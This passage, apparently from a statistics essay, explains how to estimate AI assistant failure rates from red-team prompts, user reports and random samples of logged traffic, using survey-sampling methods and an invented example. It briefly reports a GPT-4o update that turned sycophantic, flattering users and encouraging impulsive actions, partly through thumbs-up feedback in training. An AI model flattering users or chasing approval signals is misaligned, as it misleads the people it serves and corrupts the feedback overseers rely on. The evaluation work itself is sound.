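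The interview study is evidence that these practices exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people with visible public data sets. Of the 22 participants, 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry. Company red teams may keep better records, or at least different ones.

### How a failure becomes a user report

A failure gets reported only if the user notices it, minds it, and takes the trouble to report it. If users notice 20% of failures, mind half of those, and report a fifth of the ones they mind, they will report 2% of all failures. These three shares can vary widely between kinds of failure. For example, users easily notice an insult, but someone who had to ask for a drug dose can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

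Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* gives some evidence about whether users notice bad answers. Its researchers used Claude models to examine 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion or scripting a breakup message word for word. About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Most of these users went on expressing the belief and showed no regret. People who think an assistant has helped them uncover a conspiracy have no reason to report its answer as an error.

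The study found that some users expressed regret, often after sending a message the assistant had written for them. Its researchers treat their counts as a likely lower bound, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The same applies to thumbs-down ratings, because a user who discovers a week later that an answer was wrong would have to go back and find it to rate it.

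Users sometimes approve of responses in which something has gone wrong. *Who's in Charge?* also found that, among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the pattern reversed in some cases, so approval at the time does not always last. Potential for distortion is not the same as harm, and the graders labelled whole conversations rather than individual turns. Still, an analyst who treated a thumbs-up as a sign that nothing had gone wrong would have rated these conversations as better than average.

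In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift.

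User reactions also affected the decision to release. OpenAI had tested the new version with a small number of users and compared the results on measures that included thumbs votes. These users seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company followed the users' reactions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. Choosing the users at random would not have prevented the mistake, because the faulty behaviour itself raised the score on the measure.

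This is good evidence that users can approve of bad behaviour, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed. The update combined several changes, OpenAI describes its account as an early assessment, and it did not report a test that isolated the effect of the votes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" more generally. Feedback was also useful as one of the signals OpenAI monitored after the release, and within two days the company had concluded that something was wrong. OpenAI also maintains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which seems right, but some failures never receive one.

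Users who notice a failure and mind it still have to report it, and people drop out at every step. Elliott and Valliant cite a study of recruitment for an internet survey panel in which just over 6% of those who clicked through from a banner advertisement completed all the steps to join. Clicking a thumbs-down button is much easier than joining a panel, but a written complaint can take several steps, and the people who complete them are unlikely to be typical users.

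People's willingness to report can also change over time. In Claude's feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, *Who's in Charge?* found a rising share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, particularly after May 2025, around when two new Claude models came out. The paper does not attribute the rise to the models, because the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. A trend in feedback can come from a change in P(*Y* | *X*) or in P(*S* | *Y*, *X*), and the feedback alone cannot show which.

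### Reports in the invented example

Suppose that users in the invented example report 2% of failures and 0.1% of harmless turns, and that these rates are the same for every kind of turn. Reports of harmless turns might come from people who disliked a correct answer or pressed the wrong button. Suppose also that a grader checks every report and makes no mistakes.

| Kind of turn | True failures | Failures reported | Harmless turns reported | Share of failures among reports | True failure rate |
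|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 900 | 18 | 8,999 | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| Health questions | 1,900 | 38 | 948 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Attempts to get round refusals | 2,000 | 40 | 48 | 45% | 4% |
| All | 4,800 | 96 | 9,995 | 0.95% | 0.048% |

Users send 10,091 reports, of which 96 concern real failures. Failures make up 0.95% of reports, which overstates the failure rate by a factor of 20 because users are 20 times as likely to report a failure as a harmless turn. Dividing reported failures by total turns gives 0.96 per 100,000, which understates the rate by a factor of 50 because users report only one failure in 50.

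Sorting the reports by kind of turn does not make selection ignorable, because failed turns are still more likely to be reported than other turns of the same kind. The share of failures among the reports is 20 times too high for ordinary use, 19 times for health questions and 11 times for attempts to get round refusals. The last factor is smaller because selection multiplies the odds of failure by 20, and a share cannot go above 100%.

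The assumption that users report all kinds of failure equally often is also generous. People who talk the assistant into breaking its rules have little reason to report it, because they got what they wanted. If they never do, 2,000 of the 4,800 failures, or 42%, never enter the data, and the number of reported failures drops from 96 to 56. Even an analyst who knew that users report 2% of the other failures would divide 56 by 0.02 and estimate 2,800 failures, or 28 per 100,000 instead of 48.

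The analyst could not detect this from the reports. The original 96 reported failures are equally consistent with 480 failures in the traffic, if users report 20% of them, and with 48,000, if they report 0.2%. Zhang warns that it may be impossible to verify the conditions for valid inference using only the data behind the estimate. Zhang concludes that the investigator may still need a probability sample in some situations, though it can take far fewer resources when a large non-random data set is already available.

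## Estimating the failure rate from a random sample of traffic

Anyone with access to the logs can estimate the failure rate from a random sample, without knowing why users report failures or how red teams choose their prompts. Suppose an auditor in the invented example draws 20,000 of the week's 10 million turns uniformly at random, and a grader who makes no mistakes finds 10 failures. The estimate is 50 failures per 100,000 turns, close to the true rate of 48, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 92.

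The interval excludes true rates that would make this result surprising. If the true rate were 24 per 100,000, a sample of this size would contain 10 or more failures only 2.5% of the time. If it were 92, the sample would contain 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 19 to 81 instead. It assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only 10 failures, however many turns the sample has.

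### Why the random draw is enough

The case for this method goes back to Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had wanted to keep a sample of the 1921 census that would represent the whole country. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages for seven characteristics, such as the birth rate, closely matched the national averages. The sample's averages for other characteristics often differed from the national ones.

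Neyman objected that the accuracy of such a sample depends on assumptions that nobody can test without an extensive enquiry. One is that the characteristic of interest varies linearly with the ones used for matching. When he plotted income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear. With random sampling, an investigator can construct intervals that will be wrong no more often than a stated limit, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Neyman's objection also applies to a set of test prompts chosen to match the traffic's topics and languages.

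The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the auditor knows them. Let *N* be the number of turns in the traffic, *y*ₖ be 1 if turn *k* is a failure and 0 if it is not, and πₖ be the turn's inclusion probability. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which Rao and Fuller (2018), in *Sample Survey Theory and Methods*, trace to papers from the early 1950s, is

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*ₖ/πₖ,

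where the sum runs over the sampled turns. A turn with a 1 in 500 chance of selection stands for 500 turns. In the example every turn has that chance, so 10 failures stand for 5,000 in the traffic, or 50 per 100,000.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. Turn *k* contributes *y*ₖ/πₖ if it enters the sample and nothing otherwise. It enters with probability πₖ, so its average contribution is πₖ × *y*ₖ/πₖ = *y*ₖ. Adding these averages over all the traffic and dividing by *N* gives the true rate. This holds regardless of which turns fail or why, but every πₖ must be above zero, because a turn with no chance of being sampled never contributes to the estimate.

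A margin of error also requires an estimate of the variance. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) states that this estimate can be unbiased only if every pair of turns has some chance of entering the sample together. An auditor who picks a random starting point and then takes every 500th turn gives each turn a 1 in 500 chance of selection, so the estimated failure rate is unbiased. But two consecutive turns can never both be in the sample, so the auditor needs a model of how failures are spread through the log to say how precise the estimate is. Drawing turns at random, regardless of their order, avoids this problem.

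As Rao and Fuller note, precision depends mainly on sample size and hardly at all on the share of traffic the sample covers. Ten failures in 20,000 sampled turns would give practically the same interval even if the product had produced a billion turns that week. To halve the standard error, the auditor would need to sample four times as many turns.

### Letting red-team findings and flags guide the draw

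In a simple random sample of 20,000 turns, about 18,000 would be ordinary use, which almost never fails. Only about 100 would be attempts to get round refusals, though such attempts account for 2,000 of the week's 4,800 failures. The red team has already shown that these attempts are worth watching. The auditor can use this information in *stratified sampling*, which involves sorting the whole log into groups before the draw and sampling the suspect groups more heavily. The auditor then applies the Horvitz–Thompson formula to the result.

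Neyman showed that, for a fixed total sample size, the standard error is smallest when the number drawn from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate *p*, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The best allocation in the example is as follows.

| Kind of turn | Turns in the week | Turns drawn | Each stands for | Failures expected in the sample |
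|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 9,000,000 | 12,654 | 711 | 1.3 |
| Health questions | 950,000 | 5,968 | 159 | 11.9 |
| Attempts to get round refusals | 50,000 | 1,378 | 36 | 55.1 |

Suppose the sample contains 1, 12 and 55 failures. The unweighted rate would be 68 in 20,000, or 340 per 100,000. With the weights, the failures represent about 711, 1,910 and 1,996 turns, or 46 per 100,000. The standard error is 10.1 per 100,000, compared with 15.5 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 47,000 turns to match that precision.

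Sorting mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If a program puts some health questions in the ordinary group, those turns still have a known probability of being sampled, so the weights are still correct. For the same reason, the auditor can use any hunch or classifier score to form the groups, as long as the groups are fixed before the draw and each is sampled at random. Adding cases afterwards because they look interesting does bias the estimate. For example, adding five failures from user complaints to the original 10 would raise it from 50 to 75 per 100,000.

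Neyman warned that a badly chosen allocation can give a worse estimate than a simple random sample. If the auditor copied the red team's mix, with 75% attempts to get round refusals and only 5% ordinary use, the standard error would be about 29 per 100,000, nearly twice that of a simple random sample. Using the red team's failure rates in the allocation formula would be worse still. The red team found no failures in ordinary use, so the formula would assign that group no turns, and the estimate would miss 900 failures and average 39 per 100,000. Discussing a survey of Polish workers, Neyman generally advised against a similar omission, skipping districts with few workers, because together those districts could contain as many workers as the others. His survey used a preliminary sample of 235 small districts to learn how much they varied before the main draw of 1,621.

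An auditor with no good guess about the failure rates can give each group a share of the sample equal to its share of the traffic. This is safe, but in the example it lowers the standard error only from 15.5 to 15.4.

User flags are of limited use for estimating the failure rate. The 10,091 reports in the example include 96 failures, a much higher concentration than in the traffic. However, grading every report would use up half of the 20,000 turns the auditor can grade, and the standard error would rise to about 22 per 100,000, because 98% of failures are among the turns nobody reported. If the sample is split between flagged and unflagged turns, the best allocation includes only about 90 of the reports. Reading them all may still be worthwhile to learn what goes wrong.

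Even with the best allocation, the sample has a 28% chance of containing no failure from ordinary use, and the usual variance formula would then treat nine million turns as adding no uncertainty. Auditors should therefore be cautious about a narrow interval when a large group has produced one failure or none. *Variance estimation for ensemble-based model-assisted survey estimators using U- and V-statistics* (2025) notes that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator can be rather inefficient. Predictions for the unsampled turns can make it more precise while keeping the random sample.

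### Many turns from one user or conversation

A grader has to read everything that came before a reply in order to judge it, so it takes less work to sample whole conversations and grade every reply in them than to sample the same number of replies individually. The estimate remains unbiased, but failures tend to cluster within conversations. If the assistant has accepted a false claim about a drug, for example, it may give several wrong answers, and the auditor learns little from grading the fifth after grading the first.

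The *design effect* measures the loss. It is the variance of the estimate under the actual design divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same number of turns. When the conversations are of equal length, it is approximately

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of turns graded per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns in the same conversation. Suppose the auditor draws 2,000 conversations of 10 turns each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 20,000 turns are worth about 7,100 independent ones and the standard error rises from 15.5 to 26 per 100,000.

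Sampling by user can be worse, even with a weaker correlation. If the auditor takes 200 users with 100 turns each and ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9 and the standard error is 51 per 100,000, which is more than the failure rate. Neyman preferred many small units to a few large ones for this reason. He compared sampling a few large districts to staking £100 on one bet instead of dividing it among a hundred bets.

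This loss comes from how the auditor draws the sample, not from clustering in the traffic. If the auditor draws individual turns at random from the whole log, the standard error for that week's rate is 15.5 per 100,000, even if one user caused half the failures. An auditor who needs to draw whole conversations can get a valid confidence interval by treating the conversation as the unit, for instance by repeatedly resampling conversations and recalculating the rate each time.

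### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that a language model does the grading, with a *sensitivity* of 90% (it catches 90% of failures) and a *specificity* of 99.95% (it passes 99.95% of harmless turns). Out of 100,000 turns with 48 failures, it will flag about 43 of the failures and about 50 of the 99,952 harmless turns. The measured rate is then about 93 per 100,000, nearly double the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the interval around this estimate but would not correct the error.

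The false alarms dominate because failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which the two kinds of error cancel. For this grader, that rate is about 498 failures per 100,000 turns. The grader overstates any true rate below that and understates any above it.

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, a simple formula from 1978 undoes the error. The *Rogan–Gladen estimator* is

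corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this is (0.00093 − 0.0005)/0.8995, which gives 48 per 100,000 again, apart from rounding.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity, which is hard to measure. An auditor who thought the specificity was 99.99% would get a corrected rate of 92 per 100,000, and one who thought it was 99.9% would get a rate below zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible result like this means the assumed sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the measured rate. Their example is HIV among 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid test. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV, one of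 whom had tested positive, and the standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points.

An auditor can use their variance formula to work out how many labels are needed. The formula adds the uncertainty from three sources: the main sample, the known failures used to measure sensitivity, and the known harmless cases used to measure specificity. In the invented example, correcting for the grader's errors would raise the standard error from 15.5 to 24 per 100,000 even if its sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. If the auditor estimated them from 200 known failures and 2,000 known harmless turns, the standard error would be about 61 per 100,000. Nearly all of this further increase comes from the harmless turns, because the auditor would expect only one false alarm among the 2,000.

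*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) ran into this problem when measuring how often language models recommend titles that are not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the original confidence interval for the correction also performs poorly because it relies on a bell-curve approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval and recommend running a small pilot, then dividing the human labels unequally between the two kinds of case.

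It is usually better for a person to read every turn the grader flags. In a sample of 20,000, that would be only about 19 turns, of which 9 would be real failures. This removes the false alarms, so the auditor needs only the grader's sensitivity to allow for the failures it missed. The auditor can estimate sensitivity by testing the grader on the hundreds of known failures in red-team records. This requires assuming that the grader catches failures in ordinary traffic as often as it catches the red team's, which may overestimate the grader's sensitivity if the red team's failures are more blatant.

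Low sensitivity is also a serious problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language-model grader for agents that carry out transactions with customers detected about a fifth of the known failure patterns. On one set of conversations it reported no failures, and no correction can recover a failure rate from a count of zero. The paper cautions that its figure counts patterns of failure rather than individual turns, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the undercount.

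All of this assumes that somebody knows the right labels, but experts may disagree on difficult judgments. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to distressed users were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. An auditor who treats one clinician's labels as the truth may correct the grader towards that clinician's opinion.

An auditor may have to account for clustering and grader error together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for scientific peer reviews, using a classifier to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. The study resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times. Each time, it also redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the labelled examples and used them to correct the estimate. The resulting interval accounts for both sources of error,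 but it assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on all pairs.

### Turns the sample cannot reach

If a developer excludes users who opted out of data sharing, business accounts or conversations with attachments, the estimate covers only the remaining turns, and the sample can't be used to tell how often the excluded ones fail. Suppose the exclusions cover 20% of the traffic and the remaining turns fail at a rate of 48 per 100,000. The overall rate is 38 per 100,000 if the excluded turns never fail, and 86 if they fail five times as often as the rest.

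Excluded traffic may differ from the traffic that can be sampled, since business customers may use their own system prompts and tools, and people who discuss sensitive matters may be more likely to opt out. Deletion is especially a problem if users tend to delete conversations that went badly, because whether a conversation is excluded then depends on whether the model failed. Rao and Fuller observe that early theoretical work on sampling largely ignored gaps in coverage and measurement errors, so the classical guarantees do not allow for them. An auditor should report the share of traffic excluded along with the failure rate.

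The sample also covers only one week's turns and the system deployed that week. Applying the failure rate to a future model assumes that the new model will fail as often on similar turns and that users will keep bringing it similar work. Replaying past traffic through the new model tests the first assumption but not the second.

### Figures that developers have published

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often three kinds of distress appear in ChatGPT's traffic.

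| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages | Messages per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 10 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 50 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 30 |

The share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do, so the choice of unit matters a lot. The two figures for suicide are also defined differently. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

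These figures describe what users wrote, not whether ChatGPT replied badly, so none of them is a failure rate. For the replies, OpenAI reported only relative changes, without the rates before or after. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common for the first two kinds of conversation and about 80% less common for the third. A 65% reduction could mean that bad replies to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts fell from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each message gets one reply, the first would leave 3.5 failures per 100,000 turns across all traffic, and the second 0.35.

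The post also reports that the updated model met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The other 8% can't be used in place of the missing rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, and that their error rates don't represent average traffic.

OpenAI called the traffic figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. It did not describe how it selected the messages, how many it examined or which accounts it left out, and it gave no uncertainty intervals. Other studies disclosed more. *Who's in Charge?* reported how many Claude conversations it sampled at random and which week they came from, and Williams and colleagues listed the kinds of ChatGPT traffic they excluded.

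The post also doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether OpenAI corrected for the classifier's errors, and these omissions may matter more than the missing intervals. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it must accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, the measured rate would be 0.01% even if there were no real cases, which is the same as the published figure for psychosis and mania.

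## Reweighting selected records to match the traffic

An auditor who draws a random sample knows each turn's inclusion probability and can weight by its inverse. Nobody knows these probabilities for red-team records or user reports, but an analyst can estimate them and use the same formula. Elliott and Valliant call this *quasi-randomisation*, because it treats the records as if a random process with unknown probabilities had selected them. The inverse of an estimated inclusion probability is a *pseudo-weight*. The method has four steps:

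1. Choose features, such as topic or language, that are available for both the selected records and the traffic.
2. Draw a random *reference sample* of the traffic and note the features of each turn. Nobody has to grade these turns.
3. Use the two data sets to estimate how likely a turn with given features was to enter the records.
4. Weight each record by the inverse of that estimate and calculate the weighted share of failures.

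The second step is essential because a biased sample cannot be corrected using its own data alone, as Wu (2022) explains in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*. For example, two thousand red-team prompts do not show how many health questions users ask. A developer with complete logs can use all the traffic instead of a reference sample.

### Post-stratification

In the simplest case, called *post-stratification*, the analyst uses the features to sort turns into a few groups and assumes that every turn in a group had the same chance of selection. Each record's weight is then the number of turns in its group divided by the number of selected records in that group. The arithmetic is the same as for a stratified sample, but nobody drew the records at random within the groups.

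In the invented example, the weights are 90,000, 2,375 and 33.

| Kind of turn | Red-team prompts | Turns each stands for | Red-team failures | Estimated failures in traffic | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 100 | 90,000 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Health questions | 400 | 2,375 | 8 | 19,000 | 1,900 |
| Attempts to get round refusals | 1,500 | 33 | 300 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 2,000 | | 308 | 29,000 | 4,800 |

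The estimated failure rate is 0.29%, or 290 per 100,000. The raw rate of 15.4% was about 320 times the true rate. Reweighting removed most of that error, but the estimate is still six times the true rate. The remaining error comes from the red team's skill, which the method can't correct for because it gives every health question the same weight.

Reweighting on a better feature would make the estimate more accurate. Suppose again that the system fails only on tricky health questions, which make up half of the red team's health questions and 5% of users'. If the analyst can recognise tricky questions in both data sets, each of the red team's 200 tricky questions stands for 237.5 turns, and the eight failures stand for 1,900, which is correct. The overall estimate falls to 119 per 100,000. It is still too high because the red team's attempts to get round refusals are also harder than users'.

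Reweighting by kind of turn helps much less with user reports. In the example, it lowers the share of failures only from 0.95% to 0.77%, because the reports already had nearly the same mix of turns as the traffic. The reweighted share is still 16 times the true rate.

### Estimating the chance of selection

Post-stratification becomes impractical with many features, since ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 groups, and many of them will contain no records. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, by Yilin Chen, Pengfei Li and Changbao Wu, uses a formula for the chance of selection instead. Let π(*x*, θ) be the probability that a unit with features *x* enters the records, where θ stands for unknown coefficients, usually those of a logistic regression. If the analyst had the features of every unit in the population, θ could be estimated by ordinary maximum likelihood.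 With only a reference sample, the analyst maximises

Σ_A log[π(*x*ᵢ, θ) / (1 − π(*x*ᵢ, θ))] + Σ_B *d*ᵢ log[1 − π(*x*ᵢ, θ)].

The first sum runs over the selected records (A) and the second over the reference sample (B), where *d*ᵢ is the number of units that reference unit *i* represents. The second sum is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of a population total.

For a logistic regression, the best θ makes the expected number of records with each feature equal to the actual number. If the only feature is the kind of turn, 950,000 × π must equal 400, the number of health questions the red team asked. This gives π = 1/2,375, the same as post-stratification.

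The method assumes ignorable selection, overlap and independence. Independence here means that, given the features, the selection of one unit does not affect the selection of another. Wu notes that this is doubtful when units enter in clusters. Red-team prompts often do, because a tester who finds a trick that works will write variations on it. Elliott and Valliant recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data and recalculating the weights each time. For red-team records, resampling all of a tester's prompts together would make more sense than resampling single prompts.

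The assumption that selection is ignorable is harder to defend. In *Use of Nonprobability Samples for Official Statistics, State of the Art*, Pfeffermann and Sverchkov think that selection is likely to depend on the outcome in practice. For example, people's political leanings may affect whether they take part in a voluntary web survey on politics. They also report a later criticism that the likelihood above is inefficient because its second sum ignores relevant information about the features of the selected records.

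### How well it worked on survey volunteers

Chen, Li and Wu tested the method on artificial populations of 20,000, in which four features affected both the outcome and the chance of selection. Over 10,000 simulated samples, the raw average was 28% too high. Weights that used all four features reduced the error to less than 1%. When the researchers left out one feature, the weighted average was still about 25% too high, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in fewer than 4% of samples. This was a harsh test because the omitted feature varied far more than the other three, but an analyst could not have detected the error from the intervals alone.

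They then used real data on 9,301 people from a 2015 data set collected by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Eight vendors had recruited the participants, using unknown methods. About 42% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 26% and 31% in two large government surveys that served as reference samples. About half did volunteer work, compared with a quarter of people in the government survey that included a question about it.

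The researchers first weighted the sample by eight features, including age, race, region and education, which changed the results modestly. With the larger government survey as the reference, the share who voted in local elections fell from 75.0% to 71.3%, and the share who took part in school groups fell from 21.0% to 20.2%. With the other survey as the reference, the share in school groups was 20.7%. Adding features available only in that second survey, including volunteer work, lowered this share to 13.7% and the share active in service organisations from 13.5% to 9.0%.

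The paper attributes these drops mainly to the feature for volunteer work. This is plausible because volunteers were heavily overrepresented in the sample and are more likely to join such groups. Weighting by age and education could not fully correct for their overrepresentation. An analyst who weights red-team prompts by topic and language but not by difficulty may have the same problem.

Chen, Li and Wu also compared the weighted estimates with two other kinds, which rely wholly or partly on predicting people's answers. They took the close agreement between the three as a sign that the models fitted reasonably well. That seems too generous, because methods that use the same features can share the same error. The three estimates for school groups agreed to within 0.2 percentage points even before the extra features were added, when they were about seven points higher. Without true values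 for comparison, the study can show only that the choice of features matters a great deal.

Elliott and Valliant cite a 2010 review of 19 studies that gave the same questionnaire to random samples and to online volunteers. Only one study found consistently equivalent results between the two groups, and weighting generally did little to reduce the differences.

### Separating red-team prompts from traffic

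A red-team prompt that was never in the traffic has no inclusion probability in the usual sense, but an analyst can still calculate its *density ratio*, which is the frequency of its features in the traffic divided by their frequency among the red-team prompts. Health questions make up 9.5% of the traffic and 20% of the prompts, so their density ratio is 0.475. The ratio is 18 for ordinary use and 0.0067 for attempts to get round refusals. These ratios are proportional to the weights of 2,375, 90,000 and 33, so they give the same estimate of 0.29%.

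With many features, the analyst can train a classifier to guess whether an item came from the red team or the reference sample. Elliott and Valliant derive the weight from the classifier's odds:

weight ∝ *d* × P(reference sample | *x*) / P(selected records | *x*).

Suppose the reference sample has 20,000 turns, each representing *d* = 500 turns of traffic. About 1,900 of them will be health questions, and the red team has another 400. A well-calibrated classifier will therefore put the odds that a health question came from the traffic at 1,900 to 400, or 4.75. Multiplying by 500 gives a weight of 2,375 again. The classifier can be a logistic regression or a more flexible method, such as an ensemble of decision trees.

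An easy mistake is to weight each prompt by the inverse of the classifier's probability that it came from the red team. In the example, this gives an overall failure rate of 1.7% instead of 0.29%, because these weights match the prompts to the pooled data set of 22,000 items, which includes the red team's prompts, rather than to the traffic. In simulations by Chen, Li and Wu, these weights left at least half of the original error even when the analyst used all the right features.

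More features make ignorable selection more plausible, but they can also remove overlap. Red-team prompts often have a recognisable style, and if a classifier can always identify them, none of them resemble real turns. Features that reveal only which template a tester used are therefore harmful if they are unrelated to failure. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* advises collecting features that are related to participation and could also predict the outcome.

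Weighting cannot produce a failure rate from an archive that contains only successful attacks. Elliott and Valliant describe a version of the method for data sets with only one outcome, such as injury records. It compares the people in those records with the injured people in the reference sample. For an archive of failures, the analyst would need failures from a reference sample of the traffic. The weights could then adjust the archive's mix of failures to match the traffic, but the failure rate would have to come from the reference sample.

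### Signs that the weights are failing

Very large weights make an estimate unstable. Each of the red team's ordinary prompts stands for 90,000 turns, so a single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 290 to 1,190 per 100,000. A common measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, which Meng (2022), in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, gives as

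*n* / (1 + CV²),

where *n* is the number of records and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example CV is 3.9, so the 2,000 prompts carry the weight of about 123. A random sample of 123 turns would have a 94% chance of containing no failures at all.

The usual standard error can hide this. In the example it is only 67 per 100,000, because ordinary use again adds nothing to it, and the resulting 95% interval of about 160 to 420 excludes the true rate of 48. The theory behind the likelihood method also assumes that inclusion probabilities do not differ by orders of magnitude, but here the largest is 2,700 times the smallest.

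Pfeffermann and Sverchkov describe a method that sorts records into groups by their estimated inclusion probability and gives every record in a group the same weight. This can even out some extreme weights, but it can't make up for having only a hundred ordinary prompts.

The problem is worse if a kind of turn has no prompts at all. If the red team had skipped ordinary use, the weights would add up to one million instead of ten million. Dividing the 29,000 estimated failures by all ten million turns gives a rate of 0.29%, which assumes that ordinary use never fails. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 2.9%, which assumes that ordinary use fails as often as the rest. A large gap between the two results is a sign of missing turns. *Inferential Problems with Nonprobability Samples* (Valliant, 2015) notes that estimates with such gaps may still be acceptable if the uncovered part of the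 population resembles the covered part, which is not the case in this example.

Analysts often check whether the weighted records have the same mix of features as the population. This check is more informative for a feature that the weights did not use, because post-stratification automatically matches the features that define the groups. In the example, ordinary use gets exactly 90% of the weight, as it should, but the estimate is still six times too high. Comparing the share of tricky health questions in the weighted records and the population would reveal that the red team's prompts are harder.

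An auditor who can grade the reference sample should usually do that instead of reweighting. Elliott and Valliant conclude that adding non-random data is probably not worthwhile when a large enough random sample can answer the question directly. Survey researchers may not have this option, because the reference survey did not ask their question, but a developer can often grade logged turns. The earlier random sample of 20,000 turns had a standard error of only 15.5 per 100,000, while the reweighted estimate is 242 per 100,000 too high. Reweighting is most useful when nobody is allowed to read the traffic, for instance if privacy rules let an auditor see only the number of turns on each topic.

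### Whether these probabilities mean anything

In a random draw, a 1 in 500 chance means that a turn would be selected in about one of every 500 repeated draws. Valliant objects that the estimated probability for a volunteer "has no relative frequency interpretation", since some people would never visit the recruiting page, or would never volunteer if they did. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov also state that for non-random samples "no selection probabilities exist". The objection is even stronger for red-teaming because the testers wrote their own questions, so a weight of 2,375 doesn't mean that each user's health question had a 1 in 2,375 chance of becoming a red-team prompt.

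Meng replies that a non-random sample lacks only one kind of probability, the kind an investigator creates by drawing at random. Analysts can instead assume that nature selected the records by some random process, though Meng acknowledges that this takes faith. It is also not always necessary. As before, let *S* mark the turns in the records and *Y* the failures (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let *W* be a turn's weight. Then, across all the turns in the traffic,

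weighted rate − true rate = Cov(*S* × *W*, *Y*) / mean(*S* × *W*).

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the records were obtained. The weighted rate is correct if *S* × *W* is uncorrelated with failure across the traffic, and this condition does not assume that each volunteer had a probability of volunteering.

This seems to answer the objection about meaning well, but it doesn't make the weights any easier to check, because the correlation depends on outcomes nobody has observed. Sen (2026), in *Nonprobability Surveys*, accepts that analysts can assess such estimates only by judging the assumptions subjectively.

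Meng's identity also requires the records to be part of the population, so it applies to user reports but not to prompts written for a test. Reweighting test prompts still requires assuming that the model fails equally often on prompts and real turns with the same features. A small random sample of traffic can test this assumption. If the model failed on users' health questions as often as on the red team's, a grader would find about 20 failures in 1,000 of the users' questions, but in the example the grader would find about two.

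## Predicting the unobserved turns with an assumed model

Pseudo-weights come from a model of how the records were selected. An analyst can model the failures instead, using turns whose outcomes are known to predict the outcomes of the rest. Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, argues that estimating a population total always amounts to a prediction of this kind. Let *s* be the units in the sample, *r* the remaining units and *y*ᵢ the outcome of unit *i*. The total is

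*T* = Σ_s *y*ᵢ + Σ_r *y*ᵢ.

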